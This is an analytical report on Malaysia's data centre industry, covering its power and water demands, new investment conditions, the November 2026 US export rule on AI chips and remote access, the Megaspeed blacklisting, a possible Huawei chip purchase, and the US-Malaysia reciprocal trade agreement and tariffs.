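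The data centres may eventually pay a lot of tax, which would partly make up for the low number of jobs, but the government has attracted them with investment incentives that can reduce a company's tax bill for years. Much of the profit also belongs to foreign landlords, cloud companies and chipmakers. Local firms gain from land sales, cabling, cooling and maintenance, and YTL shows that a Malaysian company can own the more valuable parts of the business.

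### Power, water and neighbours

The data centres' heaviest burden on the rest of the country is their demand for electricity. Data centres used a record 9.3% of Malaysia's electricity in one week of August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). The research firm BMI expects Johor's data centres alone to go from using 6% of peninsular Malaysia's supply in 2026 to 18% in 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). Their extra demand would use up more than 90% of the growth in generation over that period, leaving little for new factories and homes.

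Getting power to Johor may be harder than generating it. Tenaga Nasional, the national electricity company, plans to spend 43 billion ringgit on the grid, but big upgrades take five to ten years, while a data centre takes about two to build. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks data centres could account for about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*).

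The government expects national power demand to rise from 22.5 gigawatts in 2027 to 49.8 in 2050, and data centres' share of power use to rise from 11% to 21%. If those shares also hold for peak demand, data centres account for about 8 of the 27 extra gigawatts, and other users account for the rest. The Straits Times' headline, which has data centres doubling national demand by 2050, overstates their effect.

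Malaysia's central bank errs in the other direction by equating a 50-megawatt data centre with the electricity use of 22,000 households. At full load, the site would use 55 kilowatt-hours a day per household, several times what an ordinary Malaysian home needs. The bank may have assumed a mostly idle site, but a busy AI data centre would use as much electricity as far more homes.

The bank estimates that the same site uses as much water as 2,200 households. Data centres use water mainly for cooling, and the amount depends heavily on the design. Late in 2025 Johor banned the two categories that use the most water, which can need up to 50 million litres a day. ZDATA says it cools its Johor site entirely with treated wastewater, and NTT plans a closed circuit that reuses its water. According to Fortune (2025), Mohd Noorazam Osman, the mayor of the state capital, Johor Bahru, said that year that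 "people are too hyped up about data centers nowadays" and warned that Johor did not have enough water or power.

The sites cause other problems for the people who live next to them. In February 2026 residents of southern Johor protested against dust and other effects of construction, and Reuters called the protests the first of their kind in Malaysia. Near TM's campus at Iskandar Puteri, one owner put her new house up for sale after pylons appeared nearby, and only two potential buyers had inquired. She also blamed an oversupply of homes, and she may well be right, since Johor had 4,222 completed houses and 9,946 serviced apartments unsold in the first half of the year. The pylons may have made her house harder to sell, but one case in an oversupplied market isn't enough to tell by how much.

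### New terms for investors

By mid-2026 Malaysia's government had begun to think it had been too generous to data centres. Tanner's *Malaysia to adjust foreign investment criteria for data centres amid industry reset* quotes Johan Mahmood Merican, the top civil servant at the Treasury, as saying, "We perhaps overdid the red carpet for data centres." He said the government would use a scorecard to assess proposals on their wider economic value, instead of mostly on how much investors promised to spend. This is a sensible change, because the old approach rewarded spending on expensive imported chips as if it were local investment.

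The states have set conditions too. Developers in Johor have to show where new projects will get their electricity, and renewable power is increasingly a condition of approval. Selangor wants 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. That could give Malaysian companies more of the work, but the target will be hard to meet for chips while Malaysia has so few chip designers of its own.

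In November, the federal government's position was that a company could build a new data centre only if it could secure enough water without harming supplies to homes, according to Saidina (2026), in *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup*. Parliament heard on 7 December that operators will not be able to claim government incentives if they miss the energy and water efficiency targets they promised to meet, according to The Star's *Data centres must meet efficiency commitments or lose out on incentives* (2026).

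Stricter terms could push some projects to other countries. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, sees more interest in Thailand, where developers are building large campuses, although he still rates Johor among the most stable locations. Malaysia could probably lose some of the 43 projects still at the planning stage without much harm. If its scorecard works, the first projects to leave will be those that need the most power and water for the fewest local jobs.

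The new criteria set targets for water, power and local content, but the 2026 changes to them do not require naming final customers. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identified projects that depend on Chinese demand as the most exposed to Washington's restrictions. A data centre could meet every Malaysian target and still be unable to get chips for its main customer.

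## What happened when Washington restricted chip supplies in November 2026?

On 19 November 2026 the US government began requiring a licence to send advanced American AI chips to Malaysia and four other countries, unless the buyer is American. The new rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres in any country that rent a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. Within a week the US government had also blacklisted seven companies connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over Nvidia chips. Malaysia promised to cooperate but later said it didn't have the records it needed to do so.

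### Before November

Malaysia had already escaped one set of American limits. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have limited Malaysia's imports through 2027 to a combined score of 790 million on BIS's scale for AI chips. A Blackwell chip scores about 40,000, so Malaysia could have imported about 20,000 of them, enough for only 40 megawatts of data centre capacity. Companies that passed US vetting could have exceeded the limit.

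The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not settle what it would contain. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear for the next 18 months which older guidance still applied. In practice, Nvidia could keep selling its best chips to most Malaysian buyers without a US licence.

Malaysia added its own control in July 2025. Under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, American high-performance AI chips need a permit to leave the country, even if they are only passing through, and exporters must give 30 days' notice. Teoh connects the measure to smuggling allegations earlier that year. It had an obvious gap because Malaysia still required no licence to import the chips, and officials need to know how many arrived to check how many have left.

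### What the rule requires

BIS issued the new rule on 16 November, as President Trump began a trip to China to meet President Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely credit others with their regulations, so the decision probably came from above the Commerce Department. If so, BIS officials may have little room to soften the rule in talks with Malaysia.

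BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, and BIS may revise the text afterwards. The rule covers accelerators, and servers containing them, that already needed a licence for China, including accelerators above the main threshold of 4,800. It creates two licence requirements.

The first depends on where the chip is going. Anyone who sends a covered chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers one within those countries, needs a licence. BIS picked them because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. If the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, the supplier only has to report the sale. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor much as before, while YTL and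 TM need American permission.

The second depends on who uses the chip. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule therefore regulates the chips instead. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need the licence instead.

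"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million. About 300 Blackwell chips, or 760 older H200s, would reach that. The Blackwell chips would draw about 0.6 megawatts, less than 0.1% of the 700 megawatts that may serve the Chinese market from Malaysia. At 30% of their peak speed, they would need about 14 years to do the 10²⁶ calculations of a frontier training run. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts linked data centres together and includes indirect access, so an operator has to know who its customers' customers are.

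BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" from the remote access requirement because it does not see the same security threat in them. Social media companies and online shops use this software to choose what to show each user, so the exemption covers a large group of Chinese services. ByteDance could be only partly exempt, since it runs TikTok's recommendations and also develops general AI models.

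The table applies both tests to imaginary orders of 1,000 Blackwell chips for use in Malaysia.

| Buyer and use | Licence to bring the chips in | Licence for remote access |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company, no Chinese customers | No | No |
| American cloud company, all rented to a Chinese AI developer | No | Yes |
| TM, for the Sovereign AI Cloud | Yes | No |
| Malaysian operator, all rented to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Yes |
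| Malaysian operator, recommendations for a Chinese online shop | Yes | No |

BIS will review remote access applications case by case, so operators cannot be sure what it will approve. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat even to operators with no spare capacity, because their customers will eventually want newer chips. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, which suggests that some operators could have to defend business they had thought lawful.

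A third part of the rule, on chip design and packaging, removes some of the ways to rebut BIS's 2025 presumption that certain advanced chips are restricted. The change applies to designers in places that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Malaysia. A Malaysian designer without BIS approval could find it harder to get an ordinary chip made and packaged. That would hurt the industry Malaysia is paying Arm to help build.

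In the rule, BIS also warns governments that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further chip licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system, or Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. Import restrictions would worry Malaysia most because they could affect exporters that have nothing to do with AI chips.

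### Megaspeed and the seven listed companies

Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", so it did not originate with the Megaspeed case, but the case probably made it harder for the administration to delay. Authorities in the United States and Singapore were investigating whether Nvidia chips had gone to China through companies including Megaspeed. In November the investigation became a political crisis. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a Megaspeed officer, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Megaspeed had denied wrongdoing and said it followed all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.

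On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal request from a foreign authority. Three days later his ministry, MITI, clarified that officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but that these were routine checks and did not clear any company, Teoh reported. MITI was also asking Customs whether any imported chips had left the country. The same day, Anwar said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia.

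These statements are compatible, but they show how little Malaysia knew. MITI was still checking with Customs, so the lack of evidence meant little at that point.

The day before, Singapore had complained that it received "limited information or assistance" from US counterparts in its own 2025 investigation. That complaint makes Malaysia's claim that no foreign authority had made a formal request easier to believe.

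BIS filed the Entity List additions on 23 November and published them two days later. Each company now needs licences that BIS will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but did not state that any diversion occurred. Under that standard, BIS can also cut off other companies in the region without proving that they broke a rule.

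Press reports counted three Malaysian companies among the seven, while MITI counted two. BIS listed three under Malaysia: MSFusion Sdn Bhd, Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd and PT Megaspeed International. The Entity List groups companies by address. "Sdn Bhd" marks a Malaysian private company, and "PT" is the Indonesian equivalent. PT Megaspeed International is therefore most likely an Indonesian company for which BIS had a Malaysian address, which would explain MITI's lower count.

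### What happened to shares, loans and plans

The clearest measured effect came before BIS issued the rule. Between 10 and 13 November, YTL Power, which holds the YTL group's data centres, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. An analyst with commercial ties to YTL told Teoh that if much of it did, YTL might have trouble enforcing its contracts and finding new customers. Investors were also expecting new US controls that week, so the fall reflects their fears rather than the rule's actual effect on YTL.

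Lending slowed in the same week. Banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. The executives were well placed to know, but they were anonymous and did not give the number or value of the deals, so the figure is best read as their impression of the market. The rule came three days later and provided some of that clarity. No later account shows whether lending then resumed or got worse.

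It might stay slow because, as one of the executives put it, "no lender will touch you" if the US government opens an investigation into your company. Banks may therefore avoid a borrower with many Chinese customers even if it has applied for every licence it needs. David Black, whose research firm has worked in the AI sector, expected compliance to cost the industry more.

Forecasts made after the rule are gloomier but rest on less evidence. A Shanghai-based source who once managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". The source reasoned that about half of the electricity operators had reserved was meant for Chinese clients. As a forecast of lost business, that seems too pessimistic, because it assumes that nearly all the Chinese demand disappears, although BIS has exempted recommender systems and may license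 other uses. Operators also reserve more power than they need, so some of that capacity might never have been built.

Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, was more measured, saying that investment had become "more selective" but had not left, and that projects with mostly Chinese customers or no clear way to comply could struggle to get funding. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expected the American measures to weaken demand for AI computing at existing and new sites, with Malaysia hit especially hard, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a South Korean report. Neither Tan nor Ong estimated the size of the damage.

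Official statistics can't yet show the rule's effect. The latest investment approvals run to the end of September, and the ministry's count of projects on the peninsula stops at 1 November. Approvals for the fourth quarter should be the first figures to include several weeks under the rule. Even those could be misleading, because a company may keep its approval for years while it looks for chips or a lender.

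### How Malaysia responded

Malaysia began to respond before BIS issued the rule. On 12 November the government said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips, 박 reported, citing Reuters. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that Johari said on 18 November that Malaysia was asking Washington for clarification. He also said it would notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it officially received the requirements. The rule took effect the next day, so companies had to comply before the government could tell them what it meant. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for better guidance and support on US licensing.

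Also on 19 November, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from Customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The review was broader than the checks MITI had described a week earlier, which concerned only one company's shipments. As of 6 December, the government had not announced the results.

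Malaysia reacted faster to the Entity List additions. By 24 November, the day after the filing, it was urging data centres to cut ties with the seven companies (Goh 2026, *US AI chip blacklist*). MITI had told MIDA to notify operators that they should not host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This arguably went beyond what the US listing required, since floor space is not an item under US export rules. But a landlord could hardly house a company's servers without getting involved in their repair and replacement, so cutting all ties was the safest advice. It also carried little diplomatic risk for Malaysia, since BIS had listed none of the seven under China.

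Enforcing the rule on everyone else will be much harder. On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. "How do they expect us to enforce" the rules, he asked, when Malaysia lacked proper records of chip customers (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (2026) described the missing information as basic.

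Johari had a fair point, since the United States wrote the rule, but Malaysia lacks the records partly because it chose not to license imports or ask data centres about their users. A list of importers would show who bought the chips, but the remote access requirement depends on who rents them. To find that out, Malaysian officials would need the power to demand customer records, which the proposed law could give them. Operators with valuable Chinese contracts would probably resist the law.

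Anwar tried to keep the dispute from spreading to Malaysia's other relationships. In an interview published in late November, he said Malaysia leaned toward neither China nor the United States, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with, The Straits Times reported. By 6 December he was calling the restrictions "quite worrying" but under control, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He hoped to raise them with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, as he already had with Singapore's prime minister.

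Four of the five countries covered by the rule belong to ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, so a common ASEAN position would include all of them except Brazil. The four may find that position difficult to hold because they compete for the same data centres, and any of them could gain by getting easier licences than the others.

### Do the restrictions make Huawei's chips more attractive?

No known source published by 6 December links the November restrictions to the Huawei decision. Anwar's and Johari's reported remarks about the restrictions do not mention the Sovereign AI Cloud's chips. Any connection is therefore inferred from how the rule works.

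The rule does strengthen one argument for Huawei. In September TM could have ordered Nvidia accelerators for the cloud without a US licence. Now its supplier needs one, and BIS could delay it, attach conditions or refuse. The government would face the same uncertainty each time it wanted to expand the system. Unlike Anwar's complaint about the Cloud Act, this problem bears directly on the choice of chip. The exemption for American companies makes the problem worse for Anwar, because the easiest way to use Nvidia chips in Malaysia is now to rent computing power from an American company, the kind he wanted to avoid.

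Huawei can deliver chips without any American supplier's cooperation, and the United States would find it hard to stop the supply physically. But this does not exempt the chips from US licensing. If BIS is right that its rules cover the 910C, a shipment to Malaysia needs the new licence for the five countries as well as the permissions Huawei already lacked.

The purchase has also become riskier, because the US government can now punish Malaysia simply by leaving licence applications unanswered. The cost could quickly exceed anything Malaysia saved on the cloud. If BIS held up a Malaysian operator's accelerators for a single 100-megawatt data centre, the delay would affect about $2.5 billion of equipment, five times the cloud's budget.

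Anwar seems to weigh the larger business in much the same way. When he accepted American conditions on chips that US companies make in Malaysia, he told parliament that "we have no other choice" if the country wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, The Straits Times reported. He is therefore unlikely to risk those factories for cheaper government servers, though he might still use Huawei's offer to bargain.

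The threat to TM's own supply may also be smaller than it looks. Its application should be among the easiest from Malaysia for BIS to approve, because the cloud would serve Malaysian ministries from a known site and have no Chinese customers. The United States also has a strong reason to approve it, since Huawei could win the sale if it refused. Malaysia could test this by having a supplier apply now. Some delay would be normal, because BIS will be busy with data centres trying to meet the February deadline. But if the application were still pending in mid-2027, Huawei's offer would look much better.

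## What has Malaysia promised the United States in trade?

In October 2025 Malaysia promised to align with American export controls and to help restrict dealings with companies on the Entity List, which includes Huawei. In return it got a 19% tariff on most of its goods and a zero rate on some. The agreement has never come into force, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court removed the legal basis for the tariff. Buying Huawei's chips would therefore not break a treaty in force today. It could still lead to higher tariffs, because the US government is due to settle new tariffs on Malaysia in early 2027 and has said the rate may depend on those promises.

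### How much trade is at stake?

Malaysia sold the United States 233 billion ringgit of goods in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. In October 2026 it sold 38.3 billion ringgit, almost twice the monthly average for 2025. Electronics made up 60.4% of these exports in 2024 and probably make up more now.

Malaysia sells far more goods to the US than it buys. Its surplus ranged from $23.5 billion to $40.3 billion over the last five years, according to yam News' *馬來西亞關稅提案最高18%，部長要守住19%上限* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an official US notice. *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), ranks the US goods deficit with Malaysia as its fourteenth largest. The fact sheet gives total goods trade in 2024 as $24.9 billion, but that figure must be the deficit, since Malaysia's exports to the US alone came to more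 than $40 billion that year.

The surplus made Malaysia a target when President Trump raised tariffs in 2025, although American companies such as Intel own many of the factories that make the exports.

### What the two sides agreed

Trump and Anwar signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States would keep its general tariff on Malaysian goods at 19% and exempt certain products. GHY's *U.S. and Malaysia Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) explains that the exempt products came from a list attached to one of Trump's executive orders.

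Malaysia promised more than the United States did. It agreed to lower its duties on American goods, accept American safety standards and facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. The articles of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), reproduced by the American Presidency Project, contain the words "Malaysia shall" more than 40 times and "the United States shall" three times.

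Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, defended the deal as protection against sudden tariff increases. That was a reasonable aim for a country that exports so much to the United States, but the text gives little such protection. Article 7.4 lets either country impose additional tariffs to counter unfair trade practices or import surges, or to protect its security.

### Which clauses bear on a Huawei purchase?

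None of the articles mentions Huawei or AI chips. Several could still apply if the agreement came into force.

| Article | What it provides | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Malaysia does not discriminate against US digital services | Binding, but Malaysia may regulate in the public interest |
| 3.3 | Malaysia talks to the US before signing a digital trade agreement that threatens essential US interests | Consultation only |
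| 5.1(1) | Malaysia matches US import restrictions on other countries | Binding for a "shared" concern, with negotiable timing |
| 5.1(2) | Malaysia acts against unfair practices by foreign-controlled companies | Binding, within Malaysian law |
| 5.2(1) | Malaysia aligns with US export controls | Binding, through Malaysian regulation |
| 5.2(2) | Malaysia works toward restricting dealings with Entity List companies | Binding duty to cooperate, with no set result |
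| 5.3(3) | The US may end the deal if Malaysia signs a harmful trade pact with another country | US discretion, after consultation |
| 6.2 | State-controlled companies buy on commercial grounds | Binding |
| 7.5 | Either country may leave with 180 days' notice | Full discretion |

Article 5.2 is the most serious obstacle to a Huawei purchase. Its first paragraph commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" them. TM would not be backfilling by buying from Huawei, because backfilling means selling a customer what American firms may not. But "undermine" is a broader term, and a public order for thousands of 910Cs would plainly weaken General Prohibition 10, the US export control that BIS applies to Ascend chips.

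The wording leaves room to argue that Malaysia's duty is a weaker one. The sentence begins with a promise that Malaysia shall "cooperate with the United States to regulate" trade in sensitive technology, and the words about aligning follow in the same list. Malaysia could argue that it only has to cooperate toward alignment, while the United States could argue that alignment is a separate duty. The American reading seems more natural, because the negotiators probably wouldn't have written "all" if they only wanted talks.

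The second paragraph goes further than the Entity List does on Huawei. The list does not itself stop anyone from buying Huawei's products, but the agreement refers to "transactions" with listed companies, which covers buying as well as selling. However, Malaysia only has to cooperate "with a view to restricting" these transactions, in keeping with its own law, so it could hold talks and tighten some rules while still letting TM buy from Huawei.

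Article 5.1(1), which covers matching American restrictions, drew much of the criticism in Malaysia but matters less to the Huawei decision. It applies when the United States restricts imports from another country and notifies Malaysia. The BIS guidance on Ascend chips is an export measure, so it would not trigger this provision, though an American ban on importing Huawei servers might.

Huawei's reported discounts could raise a separate problem under Article 5.1(2), which requires Malaysia to address unfair practices by foreign-controlled companies on its territory if they lead to "a reduction in U.S. exports to Malaysia". If Huawei's local business won the contract by selling below cost, Nvidia would have lost an export sale. The US would have to show that the price was unfair and that Huawei, which says its employees own it, counts as a company "owned or controlled by third countries".

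Article 6.2, which could help either side, requires state-controlled companies to buy on commercial grounds and not to discriminate against American goods. The text does not define state control, so it is uncertain whether the article would cover TM. Malaysia's reported position that the choice is purely commercial matches this standard, and a second tender open to Nvidia and AMD would be the best proof of it. The 910C becomes cheaper to own when its price falls to roughly a third of Nvidia's price per chip. If Malaysia then chose Huawei at a price well above that, the commercial explanation would be harder to defend.

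The digital trade articles are easier to satisfy. Malaysia would not have to consult the Americans under Article 3.3, because a chip order is not a digital trade agreement. An American cloud company might complain under Article 3.2 that the government had reserved sensitive government data for TM, but it could do so whichever chips TM used. Article 3.4 bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over or use particular technology as a condition of doing business, but it exempts government purchasing.

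Article 5.3(4) suggests that the negotiators did not mean to ban purchases from Huawei. It forbids Malaysia to buy nuclear reactors, fuel rods or enriched uranium from "certain countries" unless no comparable supplier exists. The negotiators wrote no similar ban for computer chips, although BIS had warned about Huawei's Ascend chips five months earlier.

### Is the agreement in force?

The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, or on another date they agree on. Malaysia still had not ratified it in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the government would carry out assessments and consult members of parliament before deciding, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before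 US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). No ratification had been reported by early December.

By then the 19% tariff at the centre of the deal was no longer in force. Trump had based it and his other "reciprocal" tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law for national emergencies. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise such tariffs.

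On 15 March Johari said of the agreement, "It is not on hold. It is no longer there, it's null and void," according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The government backed away from this statement the next day, then reconfirmed it on 17 March, according to *The Latest on Southeast Asia* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS noted that Malaysia would be the first country to abandon a trade deal with Trump if the decision stood.

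It does not seem to have stood, since a government has no reason to consult parliament about ratifying an agreement that no longer exists. In November Johari himself relied on the deal to argue that total tariffs on Malaysian goods must not exceed 19%, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026).

The ruling removed the legal basis for the tariff, but the articles on export controls, digital trade and state companies never depended on the emergency law. Nor does an American court's reading of an American statute cancel a document that two governments signed. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* therefore goes too far in saying that the ruling removed the legal instrument on which the entire agreement rested. As of December 2026, the agreement is best described as signed but unratified and not in force, with the main American concession gone.

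Signing a treaty has a limited legal effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Malaysia has joined, a signatory should not defeat the treaty's purpose before ratification, unless it has made clear that it will not ratify. One purchase of computers would hardly defeat the purpose of a broad trade agreement.

### Which tariffs apply in December 2026?

The legal basis for the general US tariff on Malaysian goods has changed twice in 2026, but the rate has changed only once. These tariffs are added to ordinary customs duties, and each has exemptions.

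| Period | General US tariff on Malaysian goods | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Until February 2026 | 19% | Emergency powers, which the Supreme Court rejected |
| February to 24 July 2026 | 10% | Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary tariff for 150 days |
| Since 24 July 2026 | 10% | Section 301 of the same Act, over forced labour |
| Proposed for 2027 | Up to 18%, or up to 25% | Section 301, over excess factory capacity |

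Section 301 lets the US government impose tariffs over foreign practices it finds unreasonable and harmful to American trade. The forced-labour tariffs cover 60 economies at rates from 10% to 12.5%, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). Malaysia is one of 17 economies at the lowest rate. Yusof's *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (2026) reported that the lower rate depends on promised reforms. Malaysia has two years to meet its commitments, according to Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026). The unratified agreement would also have given Malaysia two years to ban imports made with forced labour, so at least one of the promises in that agreement seems to remain, through US tariff law.

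A larger tariff increase may be coming. On 25 November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including Malaysia, had unreasonable policies on factory capacity. According to yam News's summary of the notice, USTR objected to Malaysia's programmes to promote production and exports, its cheap state capital for manufacturers, its weak labour protection, and its failure to deal with global excess capacity. The last objection covers imports and investment from "non-market economies", a term US officials use for China, so Malaysia's openness to Chinese business is already part of the American case for higher tariffs.

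MITI denied that Malaysia had any excess capacity that distorts world markets. Johari said the Americans were counting inputs that Malaysian factories get from countries with excess capacity. He warned parliament on 1 December that the total US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, the proposed 18% plus the existing 10%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026).

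Johari's sum is probably wrong. USTR accounted for existing Section 301 duties when it set its figures, so the new rate is not simply added to them, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). On that reading, Malaysia's total would be 18%, eight points more than now and one point below the 19% in the agreement. The other proposals support this reading, since the rates for the European Union and Japan (15%) and China (mostly 20%) follow their existing arrangements with the US. American officials appear to be rebuilding the tariffs that the court struck down. Johari may have misread the notice or found the higher number useful in a negotiation.

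Even an 18% tariff would give Malaysia little reward for signing early, because Thailand, Indonesia, Cambodia and Bangladesh face the same rate. Singapore faces 20% but could reduce that to 10% by concluding its own agreement.

If USTR finds the current talks and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, it may propose up to 25% instead, which would exceed the 19% limit under any interpretation. Comments are due by 5 January 2027, hearings begin on 25 January, and MITI expects a final rate in the first quarter. Until then, only the 10% tariff is in effect.

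### Do chips packaged in Malaysia pay?

Trump left semiconductors out of the emergency tariffs in 2025 because he planned to address them under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to threaten national security. In January 2026 he used it to put a 25% tariff on a small group of advanced AI accelerators, exempting chips for American data centres and some other uses. He left open the possibility of a broader chip tariff later.

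Malaysia packages few if any accelerators of that kind. An ordinary processor or power controller from Penang falls outside the January tariff. A broader tariff could hurt Penang badly, particularly if its rates varied by country, because US customs rulings have usually treated a chip as coming from the country where it was packaged. A die made in Taiwan and packaged in Penang would count as Malaysian.

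The proposed excess-capacity tariff would exempt goods already subject to Section 232 duties, which yam News says include semiconductor products, steel, aluminium and cars. Johari also said that semiconductors were excluded for now, but he may have been describing a wider exemption than the notice contains. If the notice exempts only the chips covered by the Section 232 tariff, most of what Penang makes would have to be on its separate list of exempt products to avoid the new tariff. That list could matter more to Malaysia's biggest export industry than the difference between 18% and 19%.

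### Did Malaysia sign away its freedom?

Critics in Malaysia, including former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, said the agreement gave up the country's freedom to set its own policy. China also objected. The government replied that the commitments were subject to Malaysian law and interests. On its page *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, MITI describes regulatory cooperation as going ahead "without compromising national laws or sovereignty".

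Malaysia's commitment on the Entity List must be consistent with its domestic law, so if that law gives the government no power to stop a company from buying Huawei equipment, the article does not create one. The commitment on export controls is "through its domestic regulatory process". This gives Malaysia a weaker excuse for not acting, because the phrase describes only how it would carry out the promise. Johari's ministry could write the regulations in its own way and at its own speed, but it would be expected to write them.

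The critics were right that the United States sets the agenda. Malaysia would align with whatever controls the United States had "in force", including ones it had no part in making. The obligation to match import restrictions starts with an American notification. The government's best argument is that Malaysia could object that it did not share the American concern, but it would be objecting to its largest export customer with its tariff rate at stake.

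After the Supreme Court's ruling, Johari called the agreement void. Lim Guan Eng, a former finance minister, then urged a refund, and the opposition alliance Perikatan Nasional asked for a briefing, according to Malaysiakini's *Guan Eng urges refund after minister says US trade deal 'null'* (2026). The domestic case for ratification is weaker than it was in 2025, because Malaysian exports already face a lower tariff than the agreement offered, and Malaysia would take on dozens of obligations in return for a tariff limit that Article 7.4 lets the US exceed. The government's reason to keep the agreement alive is that it gives Johari a specific limit to hold the US to.

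### Would buying Huawei's chips break the agreement?

If Malaysia ordered the chips now, it would not breach the agreement, because none of the clauses is in force. If the agreement took effect first, the United States could reasonably argue under Article 5.2(1) that the order undermined its export controls. Malaysia could reasonably reply that the agreement bans some nuclear purchases but no chip purchases, that BIS's guidance on Ascend rests on a presumption no court has tested, and that Malaysia had promised to act through its own regulations. The American case looks somewhat stronger if the buyer is TM rather than a ministry, because the clause refers to Malaysia's "companies".

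No tribunal would settle a dispute between the two governments. Under Article 7.4(2), a government that thinks the other has failed to comply may review the terms and act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". The US could also leave on 180 days' notice without giving a reason. The separate right to terminate over a harmful trade pact would not apply, since a chip order is not a trade pact. The penalty threatened under that provision, a return to Trump's original reciprocal tariff rate, also relied on the powers that the Supreme Court rejected.

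American officials therefore do not need a breach to retaliate, and the tariff decision gives them a convenient opportunity. They have said that Malaysia's commitments under the agreement will help decide whether the tariff is 18% or 25%. One of those commitments is to align with export controls, and officials could easily cite a signed Huawei order as a failure to keep it.

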